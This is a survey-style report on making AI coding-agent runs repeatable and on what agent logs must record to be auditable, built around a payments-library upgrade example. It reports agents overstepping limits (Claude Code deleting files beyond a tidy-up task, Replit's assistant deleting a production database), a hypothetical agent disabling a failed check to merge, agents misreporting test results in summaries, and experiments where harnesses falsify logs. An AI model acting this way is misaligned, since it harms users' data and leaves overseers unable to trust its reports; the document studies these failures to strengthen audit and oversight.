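GPT-5 did slightly better in one attempt with a clear instruction than in several retries with an unclear one. But the clarifications and the feedback were both based on the grader, so they show what an agent could do with help from someone who already knows what a correct result looks like. In the payments case, "fix whatever breaks" leaves unclear whether fees should keep their old rounding. An agent might preserve the rounding one night and not another, and both would be reasonable readings of the instruction. The engineer could have prevented this by mentioning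 rounding, but did not know that it would matter.

Plans helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude, whose success rate fell after the first round and then mostly recovered. The researchers suspect that because Claude prefers to solve tasks with code, it made changes that their review of earlier runs did not detect. They also used the true results to label those runs, which a team without a reliable grader could not do.

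Removing randomness from the model had mixed effects. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the temperature to zero and used server software that avoids the arithmetic differences behind much of the variation in the KTH study. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 13% to 18% for OpenCUA and from 15% to 21% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22% to 17% for Qwen. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude's share from 61% to 56%.

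Even at temperature zero, Qwen succeeded on 29% of single attempts but solved only 17% of tasks in all three attempts. With this setup, the model should produce the same output whenever it receives the same input. The runs must therefore have first differed in the environment, perhaps because a window opened a moment later in one run than in another and the agent saw a different screen.

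## Making runs repeatable

If the payments agent completes an upgrade on Monday night but fails at the same upgrade on Tuesday night, an engineer will want to repeat both runs and find where they first differ. This is hard because the model, the server that runs it and the agent's environment can all change between runs. How much of this the engineer has to control depends on why they are repeating the run.

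### Three kinds of repeatability

The strictest goal is for a second run to produce the same tokens as the first. A weaker goal is to start both runs with the same instruction, code, model version, harness, packages and machine, and accept that they may then go differently. The loosest goal is for the agent to succeed about as often, and fail in the same ways, whenever someone repeats the whole evaluation.

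To debug, engineers need to reproduce a run's output exactly, because a rare fault may not return when they try again. To compare two agents, evaluators need the same starting conditions for both and stable success rates over many runs. Reproducing one run exactly would be little help to them, because the copy adds no information about how often the agent succeeds.

To find out how a faulty change reached the main branch, an auditor needs the starting conditions and a record of what the agent did. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) argues that the auditor doesn't have to reproduce the model's exact output, as long as the record shows where the change came from and why the process accepted it.

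### Token sampling and rounding

Some of the variation comes from choosing tokens at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. Engineers can control this by setting the temperature to zero or by fixing the seed, the starting value of the random-number generator. Neither takes extra computing. But temperature zero sharply lowered one model's score in the KTH study and did not make its runs identical, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some leading models may not accept a temperature setting.

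The rest of the variation in a model's output comes mostly from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Language models add up long lists of numbers, often in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so the order of addition can change the total.

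The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how busy it is. Servers process requests from many users in batches and split up the sums differently for batches of different sizes, so the payments agent's output can depend on how many other people are using the same server. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives evidence against the common explanation that results vary with which processor core finishes first. In its test, a graphics processor repeats one large multiplication 1,000 times and gets exactly the same answer each time.

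Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a model choosing between "know" and "have" at the same point in two runs. "Know" was more likely in one run, by 49.75% to 43.91%, and "have" was more likely in the other, by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature zero the server picks the most likely token, so the two texts differ at that word, and the model then continues from different text in each run.

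Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores by running four small models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups, equivalent to fewer than three of the contest's 30 problems. On a set of easy programming problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.67 points. That is still about as large as the variation between runs in the KTH study, and large enough to make two similar agents hard to compare.

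One remedy is batch-invariant computation, which keeps the order of each sum the same whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. However, a test that took 26 seconds on an ordinary server took 55 seconds with the first version of the method and 42 after some improvement. Another remedy is to calculate with 32-bit numbers, which reduced the two standard deviations to zero and 0.37 points. Yuan and colleagues still store the model in 16 bits to save memory. They note that higher precision makes differences rarer but does not rule them out.

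Two widely used server programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes meant to give repeatable output. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested these modes by varying the batches, how the server divided the prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. The modes mostly worked on a Llama model, but on a Gemma model all four configurations gave mismatched numbers in every kind of test. Mismatched numbers do not always change a token, so these results overstate how often the text would differ. Qin and colleagues' own server matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

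Other designs try to reduce the slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that SGLang's repeatable mode causes a slowdown of up to 56%. It instead generates tokens at normal speed, then checks only those for requests that need identical output. *MarginGate* (2026) checks a token only when the leading candidates are nearly tied. *CoRun* (2026) pads the computation instead of checking tokens, and works better than LLM-42 when most requests need identical output.

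A company that uses a model through a provider's online service cannot apply any of these methods itself. A company that runs an open model on its own machine, one request at a time and with a fixed seed, may not need them, since *Causal Agent Replay* reports that a model set up this way repeated its output exactly.

### Changes in the model and the harness

A provider can also change the model without changing its name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two cases. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but serves it differently, perhaps with new safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the name comes to refer to a different model or no longer refers to any model.

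Facchini had models from several providers decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. A year later, providers had retired two of the four models tested in September 2025 and withdrawn a third from the interface Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage it gave them had shrunk by about a fifth. The study doesn't cover code, but a success rate measured on past upgrades could go out of date in the same way.

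Such changes seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services from 10 providers over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly available weights. A company can rule out such changes by downloading the weights and running the model itself, but it must then pay for the hardware and give up the strongest commercial models. Monitoring the service is a cheaper precaution. The paper's method, which compares the probabilities that the model gives to a single token, costs about 14 cents a year.

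The harness can change even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a run of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in its coding product:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
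- On 16 April, it told the model to write shorter messages, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and code reviews and automated tests missed the bug. If the payments company had measured its agent's success rate in February, it would have been testing a different version of the agent from the one it was running by the end of March.

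The remedy is to pin exact versions of the model, harness and prompts, and to test each update before adopting it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes handling updates to a hosted model this way, like updates to any other software dependency. But a company that had pinned Claude Code on 27 March would have kept the bug until it updated. Companies also can't pin a model that the provider withdraws, and Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than it had promised.

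### Packages, clocks and the network

Engineers can save an agent's files and installed software as a container image, and identify the image by its digest, a code calculated from its contents. Every run then starts from the same files. The image does not include anything that the agent or the tests download later. Terminal-Bench 2.0 used pinned images, but Terminal-Bench (2026) found nine tasks that had broken because something outside the image had changed.

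*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit behind that finding. It reports that 28 of the 89 tasks needed repair, including 12 such cases. The repairs raised the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 by about 12 points and moved some agents by up to three places in the ranking. Most of the gain came from correcting tests that had rejected valid solutions, so changed packages don't explain the whole gain.

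Running many agents at once can also lead package registries to limit downloads, as happened to a model developer running Terminal-Bench at scale, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). Networks also fail briefly for reasons unrelated to the code. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) attributes 15.8% of intermittent build failures to the network, and rerunning the job cleared the failure in every case observed. Other tests start failing as time passes. A payments test that uses a card expiring in December 2026 will fail in January whatever the agent does.

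An evaluator can keep local copies of packages, set a fixed date inside the container, and replace outside services with stored responses. This makes runs more repeatable but less realistic. An agent that succeeds with last spring's packages may fail with today's, and an agent without internet access can't look up the library's current release notes. Buchanan and colleagues also rerun a known correct solution to each task to see whether it still passes. The payments company could rerun a correct solution to an old upgrade before each evaluation. If that solution now fails, the environment has changed, and the company shouldn't count new failures against the agent until it finds out what changed.

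The type of processor also matters. *Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects 268 real software packages that build on one of the two main processor families but fail on the other. If an evaluator publishes a container image without naming the processor, others may therefore be unable to repeat the result.

### Memory, processing power and time

An agent can also fail because its container runs out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a February 2026 experiment that measured how much this matters. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of these amounts to no limit.

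| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| Unlimited | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Under strict limits, the system killed any container that exceeded its memory allowance, even for a moment. Tripling the allowance prevented most of these failures but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the allowance further increased the success rate by almost 4 percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra memory was helping agents solve more tasks as well as preventing crashes. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of data-science packages, which worked with plenty of memory but crashed the container under strict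 limits. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory.

The gap was smaller on SWE-bench, where giving agents five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads under 3 points on public rankings until the setups are known to match. Its staff also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but they did not measure this.

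Time limits can affect results more than memory does. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed runs on the repaired benchmark ran out of time. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI's Codex harness scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2, a simple harness from the makers of the benchmark. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long. Codex's advantage was mainly speed, which matters little to a company that leaves its agent running all night.

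Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. The organisers ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely reach, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes does. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its full run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Generous limits therefore make runs more expensive, and the scores do not reflect differences in efficiency.

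The payments company should run its own tests under the same limits as the machine that runs the nightly upgrades, even if those limits are tight. An agent that needs twice the memory available on that machine will fail there, although it may succeed on others.

### Record and replay

An engineer can repeat a run even if the model would respond differently a second time. During the run, the harness stores every model output and tool result. To replay the run, it returns the stored outputs in order without calling the model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that works this way. Recording added 23 microseconds to each step, far less than the time a model takes to respond.

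In the payments example, the recording might contain these steps:

1. The model asks for the library's release notes, and the tool returns them with the line about rounding.
2. The model edits the code that calculates fees.
3. The model asks for the test suite, and every test passes.
4. The model asks to merge the change, and the tool merges it.

A full replay repeats the same four steps every time. The engineer can pause it at any point and see what the model had read by then, which is enough to show that the release notes were in the model's context before it edited the fee calculation.

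The engineer can then change one step. Suppose the team wants the merge tool to compare charges on past transactions before it merges anything. The team replays steps 1 to 3 from the recording and runs the new merge tool live at step 4. If the tool blocks the merge, the new check would have prevented this fault. The team can keep this test and run it after every later change to the tool, without paying for model calls.

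Chawla and Koul tried this on six small incidents, including one in which an agent was asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares and instead sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. In all six, the test failed with the original tool and passed with the corrected one. They also made 192 small alterations to the corrected tools, and the tests caught every one that let the recorded harmful action through. But they built the incidents themselves, each incident has only three steps, and they used simulated models instead of real ones. The results show that the mechanism works, but they don't show how well it would work on an overnight run of several hundred steps.

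A different branch would test why the agent overlooked the rounding rule. The engineer restores the files as they were after step 1, adds "keep the old rounding" to the instruction, and lets the model continue live. One continuation proves little because the live part is random. If 8 of 10 continuations keep the old rounding with the added sentence, but only 1 of 10 does without it, the sentence probably made the difference.

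Replay can go wrong if the recording is incomplete. Chawla and Koul warn that a step that reads a clock or a database may behave differently the second time, and that any call the developers forgot to record will run live. A live step can do damage, so they advise running destructive tools in an isolated copy of the system. Jarmak describes a related failure in which an action takes effect but the harness crashes before saving the result. If the payments agent had just charged a customer, repeating that step could charge the customer twice. Jarmak proposes giving each outside action its own identifier so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat.

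A recording also cannot show how a live service would respond today. If the bank's trial server approved a payment during the original run, replay will return the same approval even if the bank has since changed its rules. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that when a changed agent makes a request the original agent never made, the recording has no response to return. The evaluator needs a rule for such requests, such as stopping the replay.

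A recording also cannot show what a new model would do, because it contains only the old model's decisions. The company would have to run the new model live. *PACE* (2026), which tests security controls for agents, reports live repeats separately from recordings, as "non-deterministic replication".

### The dispute over determinism

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that forcing models to give the same output every time harms performance and hides risks. Some methods improve accuracy by having a model solve a problem several times and taking the most common answer, but these methods don't help if every attempt is identical. A single fixed answer can also make a model look safer than it is. Joshi and colleagues report that some harmful outputs appeared only when they sampled many responses and varied the prompts, and that models that seemed perfectly reliable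 on a standard prompt often failed when the wording changed. They add that if an attacker finds a prompt that defeats a deterministic model, it will work every time.

Thinking Machines Lab, by contrast, calls accepting unexplained variation "defeatism" and warns that engineers who get used to small numerical differences may dismiss a real bug as noise.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because most of the objections apply to always choosing the most likely token or to judging a model by one run, and repeatable computation requires neither. Qin and colleagues define it as giving the same output for the same prompt and the same seed, which is the starting state of the random-number generator. An evaluator can therefore run an upgrade with 100 different seeds, see how much the results vary, and reproduce the model outputs from a failed run exactly, provided the environment responds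 in the same way. Joshi and colleagues themselves consider identical output extremely valuable for debugging and for checking that an update has broken nothing.

The payments company can therefore leave its live agent random and still require that failures be repeatable. A recording is usually enough, and it avoids the slowdown of repeatable computation. Repeatable computation has an advantage when an engineer changes something early in a run and needs to know that any later difference came from the change, not from the server's traffic.

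Mandl and colleagues propose letting the agent's work vary while keeping the conditions for accepting it fixed. Before the run, the team lists the properties that matter, such as the tested behaviour, the files the agent may change and any new dependencies. Two different patches count as equivalent if they match on these properties. This suits coding, since a bug often has several good fixes. But the proposal has no experimental results yet, and it protects only the listed properties, which might not include, for example, how fees are rounded.

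### What an evaluator must publish

For others to repeat a result, an evaluator has to publish at least the following:

- the model's exact version, its provider and the dates of the runs;
- the sampling settings and the amount of reasoning, with any seed;
- the harness version, prompts, tools and permissions;
- the versions of the benchmark and grader, including the prompt of any model used as a judge;
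- the digest of the container image, the processor type and the rules for network access;
- the guaranteed and maximum memory and processing power, and the limits on time and tokens;
- the number of runs per task, the spread of the results, and how many runs failed for technical reasons and how the evaluator counted them.

*PACE* stores most of these details in a file that other programs can read, with a code for each technical failure. Resource limits need particular care because changes to them are easy to make and hard to notice. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that one company had altered the time limits in its submission and said it had not known this was cheating.

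Readers can use Terminal-Bench's version number to tell which scores they may compare. Since version 4.0, a change in the first number means that evaluators must run the agents again. A change in the second means that they only have to grade the stored work again, and after a change in the third the old scores remain valid. Harbor is the software that runs the benchmark, and its instructions, *Submit to a leaderboard*, require every run in a submission to use the same version. Harbor Hub, where the organisers publish the tasks, asks model developers to state the version alongside their scores.

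Once a provider retires a model, nobody outside the provider can repeat the runs that used it, however well they were documented. Others can still check the grading if the evaluator has published the patches and trajectories. Terminal-Bench now requires the trajectory of every passing run.

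## What a log must record

A stored trajectory is useful only if the payments engineer, on the morning after the upgrade, can learn from it what the agent did, who authorised it, what information it acted on, what changed as a result, and whether anyone can undo the change.

Published descriptions of agents cover recording actions far more often than undoing them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers. Thirty-seven clearly described a record of the agent's actions, but only two clearly described how to recover from a bad action, and only one how someone could challenge it. Companies may have controls they do not publish, so these counts don't show how many systems lack them. In the payments case, the engineer can restore the old library within minutes, but that does not correct the fees the service charged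 overnight. To find those fees, the engineer needs to know when the new code went live.

It can also be hard to establish afterwards what authority an agent had. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) uses the example of the production database that Replit's assistant deleted. Investigators can establish that the agent acted, but perhaps not whose authorisation it had or which policy applied. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a case in which Claude Code was asked to tidy a folder and deleted all five files, including the only copy of some production credentials. In matched tests, Claude Code went beyond its task in 17.1% of runs when the prompt did not state what it was allowed to touch, and in none when the prompt did. A log therefore needs the exact wording of the instruction and the permissions in force, because an entry that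 said only "user asked for a cleanup" would not show whether the prompt had set those limits.

### A schema and five entries

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes storing eight things about every action: what the model proposed, which rules checked it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent used, the software versions, and who delegated the task. The schema below regroups these and adds the result of any check and a final status.

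| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Actor | The agent or subagent, who started it, and the permission it used |
| Inputs | The instruction, files and pages that the model had in its context |
| Intended action | What the model proposed to do |
| Tool request | The exact command that the harness sent |
| Tool response | The raw output, including any exit status or error |
| Resulting state | The files, commits or outside records that changed |
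| Verification outcome | Which check ran, on which version of the code, and its result |
| Final status | Confirmed, failed, blocked or unknown |
| Versions | The model, harness, tools and packages |

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research system that stores the complete context the harness assembles before each model call, so researchers don't have to guess from the output what the agent had read. It also stores the model name the harness requested and the one the provider reported, because a name may not always refer to the same model.

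The payments run might produce several hundred entries. The five below are invented, with digests and commit names shortened to four characters. All five have the same versions and the same actor, the upgrade agent, which is working under the engineer's instruction to merge once the tests pass.

| Field | Entry 31 | Entry 58 | Entry 203 | Entry 204 | Entry 205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Instruction | Release notes `7c1e`, `fees.py` `a41f` | Commit `5e2a` | Entry 203 | Entry 204 |
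| Intended action | Read the release notes | Replace the old rounding call | Run all tests | Merge the change | Check whether the merge happened |
| Tool request | Fetch the page | Edit `fees.py`, line 88 | `pytest tests/` | Merge `5e2a` into main | Read the latest commit on main |
| Tool response | Page `7c1e` | Edit applied | Exit status 0; 412 passed, 2 skipped | None before the timeout | `5e2a` |
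| Resulting state | No change | `fees.py` is now `90bd` | No change | Unknown | Main moved from `1b77` to `5e2a` |
| Verification outcome | None | None | Tests passed on `5e2a` | None | Main matches the tested commit |
| Final status | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed | Unknown | Confirmed |

Jarmak ties each test result to the exact versions of the code and the test program, and to the environment. Here, the result in entry 203 is for commit `5e2a`, so entry 205 can show that the merged code is the code that passed. If a colleague's change had reached the main branch between the test and the merge, the merged commit would have differed from the tested one.

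Separate fields also make a long log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a simulated attack in a log and looked for the one relevant safety check. A keyword search of the plain-text version returned 79 matches, while a search by field returned only that check. They wrote both the attack and the searches, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

### Observation and interpretation

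An exit status and a file's digest are observations, because the machine produces them regardless of what the model writes, while a statement such as "behaviour is unchanged" is an interpretation. In entry 203, the test program reported 412 passes and 2 skipped tests. The agent might summarise this as "the full suite passes and behaviour is unchanged", which omits the skipped tests and implies that rounding is unchanged, though no test checked it. If the log mixed this summary with the test output, the engineer could easily mistake it for a test result.

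Readers are poor at separating an agent's own words from the rest of its log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the logs of coding agents and asked them to identify the fault in each run and quote their evidence. The models named the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, but only 69%, 41% and 48% of the passages they quoted came from outside the agent's own words. The models overestimated these shares by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. A log should therefore record the agent's comments in a separate, labelled field.

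Researchers disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and providers may forbid customers to store it. Solozobov counts the lack of logged reasoning as a gap. For the rounding fault, the reasoning might show whether the agent noticed the line in the release notes and dismissed it, or never considered it. A team that can store the reasoning should probably do so, but treat it as interpretation, because it is the model's own account.

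### Missing entries

An accurate log can still mislead if entries are missing, which often happens when an agent uses subagents. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, so anyone following a request has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. This is much easier if every subagent includes the original run's identifier in its log entries. The operator of the program that starts the subagents is responsible for making sure they do.

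Logs often omit failed attempts too. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that emails a customer after a policy check blocked its first draft and a person approved its second. If the log shows only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was working normally or trying to get around the policy. Similarly, if the payments agent's first merge failed a required check, and the agent disabled the check and tried again, a log showing only the successful merge would look routine.

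A harness may fail to record tool calls that it rejects. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved no record of it or the rejection. In one set of tests by Dai and colleagues, SWE-agent's logs were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. The rejected calls never ran, so they changed nothing, but an auditor would still want to know what the model had tried to do.

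People can also delete whole runs. If an engineer discards three failed upgrades and keeps the fourth, the agent appears to have succeeded in one attempt out of one instead of one out of four. The company can number the runs and store each number on another machine before the run starts, so that an auditor can see when runs are missing. Markers at the start and end of each phase of a run similarly help an auditor distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

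Qu and colleagues found that a recorder attached to the command line missed what agents read and edited with their built-in tools, which bypass the command line. They also recorded the agent's own stream of events and compared the files before and after each run. The comparison can show that a file changed, however the agent changed it, but not that the agent read a password or sent a message.

Finally, the harness may send a request and receive no reply, as in entry 204. It should write the entry before sending the request and mark the result as unknown if no reply comes. Marking it as failed could lead another agent to repeat an action that had succeeded. Jarmak gives such work a separate status until someone establishes the outcome. In Jarmak's design, a worker's report can move an attempt only to "outcome ready", and completing the job requires independently observed evidence. Entry 205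 provides that evidence by recording a read of the main branch.

### Who writes the log

An agent that can edit files may be able to edit its own log, so the log should be stored somewhere the agent can't write. HarnessAudit (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system that tests agents on 210 tasks, gathers all its evidence through channels the agents can't manipulate. It records tool calls, access to files and other resources, and messages between agents, and it takes snapshots of the environment before and after each run. This exposes runs in which an agent reaches the right answer after opening a file it had no permission to read. Violations accumulated as runs grew longer, and most involved either resource access or information passed between agents.

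The harness is usually the only program that writes the log. Dai and colleagues used a language model to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. A second model gave the same result for 15 of the 16.

Careful reading does not reliably reveal that a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs, for example by recording a failed test as passed. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. A panel of people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

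Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues placed a recorder outside the harness to store every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Anything found only in this record had been omitted from the harness's log, and anything found only in the log had been invented or changed. In a test with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

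They also built a harness that changed failing test results to passing ones before the model or the log received them. The recorded messages contained the false result, but the recorder had also stored the test program's real exit status, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred. The recorder did not store the program's full output, so a false result with an unchanged exit status could go undetected. No run lasted more than seven minutes, so the method's performance on an overnight run is unknown.

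The payments company probably already has part of a second record. Its code-hosting server logs each merge, and if the tests run on a separate machine, that machine can store the tests' exit status. The company can compare both with the harness's log without building anything new.

### Hash chains

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry has a digest that covers the previous entry's digest as well as its own contents:

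digest of entry *i* = *H*(contents of entry *i*, digest of entry *i* − 1).

*H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if one character of the text changes.

Suppose entries 203, 204 and 205 have the digests `6fa0`, `c913` and `2e5d`. Someone later edits entry 203 to show no skipped tests, which changes its digest to `b27e`. The digest of entry 204 was calculated from `6fa0`, so it no longer matches the entry before it, and a program that checks the chain reports an error. To hide the edit, the person would have to recalculate the digests of entries 204 and 205, which would change the final digest. The new chain would then pass the check, but if the company had stored `2e5d` on another machine, it could compare the two final digests and detect the edit.

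Removing entries from the end of the log is even easier. If someone deletes entries 204 and 205, the remaining digests still match, and the log appears to end after the tests. Only a separate copy of the latest digest shows that entries are missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested an edit and a deletion at each of ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. Checking the chain alone detected all of these changes except the edit and the deletion of the last entry.

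Their full system, which also stores digests outside the company, detected every change they tried and added about 48 microseconds per entry. They estimate that publishing the digests on a low-cost public blockchain would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries, but recommend this mainly for disputes between organisations with no neutral party they both trust. They think a hash chain and storage that nobody can overwrite are enough for an internal audit.

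A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the harness never recorded, or show that an entry was true when it was written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the coding agent aider and made aider falsify its log during the run. Aider left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14, and all 28 chains passed verification.

### Measuring whether a run is auditable

Nian and colleagues define five dimensions of auditability, the ability to establish later what an agent did, whether it followed the rules, and who was responsible.

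| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log; average share of the necessary fields in those entries |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, in the log; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent follow the rules? | Share of rules that the auditor can decide from the log |
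| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions traceable all the way back to whoever started them |
| Evidence integrity | Is the log trustworthy? | Level 0 for no protection, 1 for append-only, 2 for hash-chained, 3 for digitally signed |

Suppose the upgrade involved 50 relevant actions, and the log records 45 of them, each with 6 of the 10 fields an auditor needs. The log covers 90% of the actions but only 60% of the detail about those it records. The two measures need to stay separate because a log can list every tool call and omit what each one did.

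A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the company requires the tests to pass on the exact code the agent merges. If the log doesn't record which commit the tests ran on, the auditor can't tell whether the agent complied. If the auditor can check the company's other seven rules, policy checkability is 7/8, or 88%.

Nian and colleagues support the framework with three sets of measurements. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 64% of which concerned tools that accepted unchecked input from the model. These findings are only indirect evidence about logs, since a project with insecure tools can still keep a complete record of their use.

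One program checked each tool call before it ran and wrote a signed, hash-chained record of it, adding a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It stopped all 48 prepared attacks, but it also stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, it would interrupt the agent three or four times in an overnight run of 300 tool calls, possibly with nobody available to approve them.

The third method hides statistical signals in the text each agent generates, so an auditor without logs can tell which agent wrote what. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. It can't recover the details of an action that left no trace.

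All three tools come from the same research group. Nian and colleagues have not yet fully audited a working system, and they do not say what score is good enough. The five questions are still a helpful checklist for a team choosing a harness. Nian and colleagues add a sixth, about what happens when logs are missing, and propose that developers publish their answers on an "Auditability Card".

Monitoring dashboards help engineers find faults, but they may not record approvals or who delegated the task, and they may not protect the record from changes. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) similarly distinguishes between having an audit log and having enough evidence to answer a particular question about a decision.

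### Common trace formats

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It represents a run as a series of timed steps called spans. Its conventions for generative AI set standard names for agent invocations, model calls and tool calls, so one program can read logs from several harnesses.

The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists their status as "Development". Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them into a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. The database company Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the old name would miss entries that use the new one. The payments company should therefore store the version of the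 conventions with each log.

Logs can use common field names and still be incomplete. Solozobov checked example traces from six formats, including OpenTelemetry's, for seven kinds of information about an agent's decision. Each trace contained between three and six of the seven in full, and none contained the agent's reasoning. One person classified a single demonstration example per format, so the results do not reliably rank the formats as companies use them.

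### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It does not require hash chains or other cryptographic protection. According to the European Commission, the Act's ordinary rules for AI systems apply to agents, which are not a separate category, and high-risk agents must meet additional requirements.

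Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* lists examples such as scoring credit applications, filtering CVs, pricing insurance and deciding who receives healthcare benefits. Writing and maintaining software is not among them, so the Act's logging duty probably does not apply to an agent that only upgrades a payments library.

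The rules could still cover a coding agent if its work formed part of a high-risk use. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines extend the high-risk category to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. That would probably include an agent that wrote a credit-scoring program and then used it to assess applicants, but it is less clear whether it would include an agent that only maintained such a program. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

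The duties have not yet taken effect. According to Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026), they were postponed to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Kelly also gives the December 2027 date for the logging duty. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advises providers to start by listing an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Such a list would also help the payments company notice if its coding agent had come to be used for a high-risk purpose.

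### Privacy

The strongest argument against logging everything is that the log becomes a second copy of the company's most sensitive data. If the payments agent opens a customer record to investigate a failing test, that record goes into the log as part of the tool response. Passwords and access keys can end up there the same way. Detailed logs also reveal how employees work, and Shi and DiFranzo cite research in which record-keeping raised concerns about surveillance and met resistance. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with the European data-protection principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary, but have not worked out how to reconcile the two.

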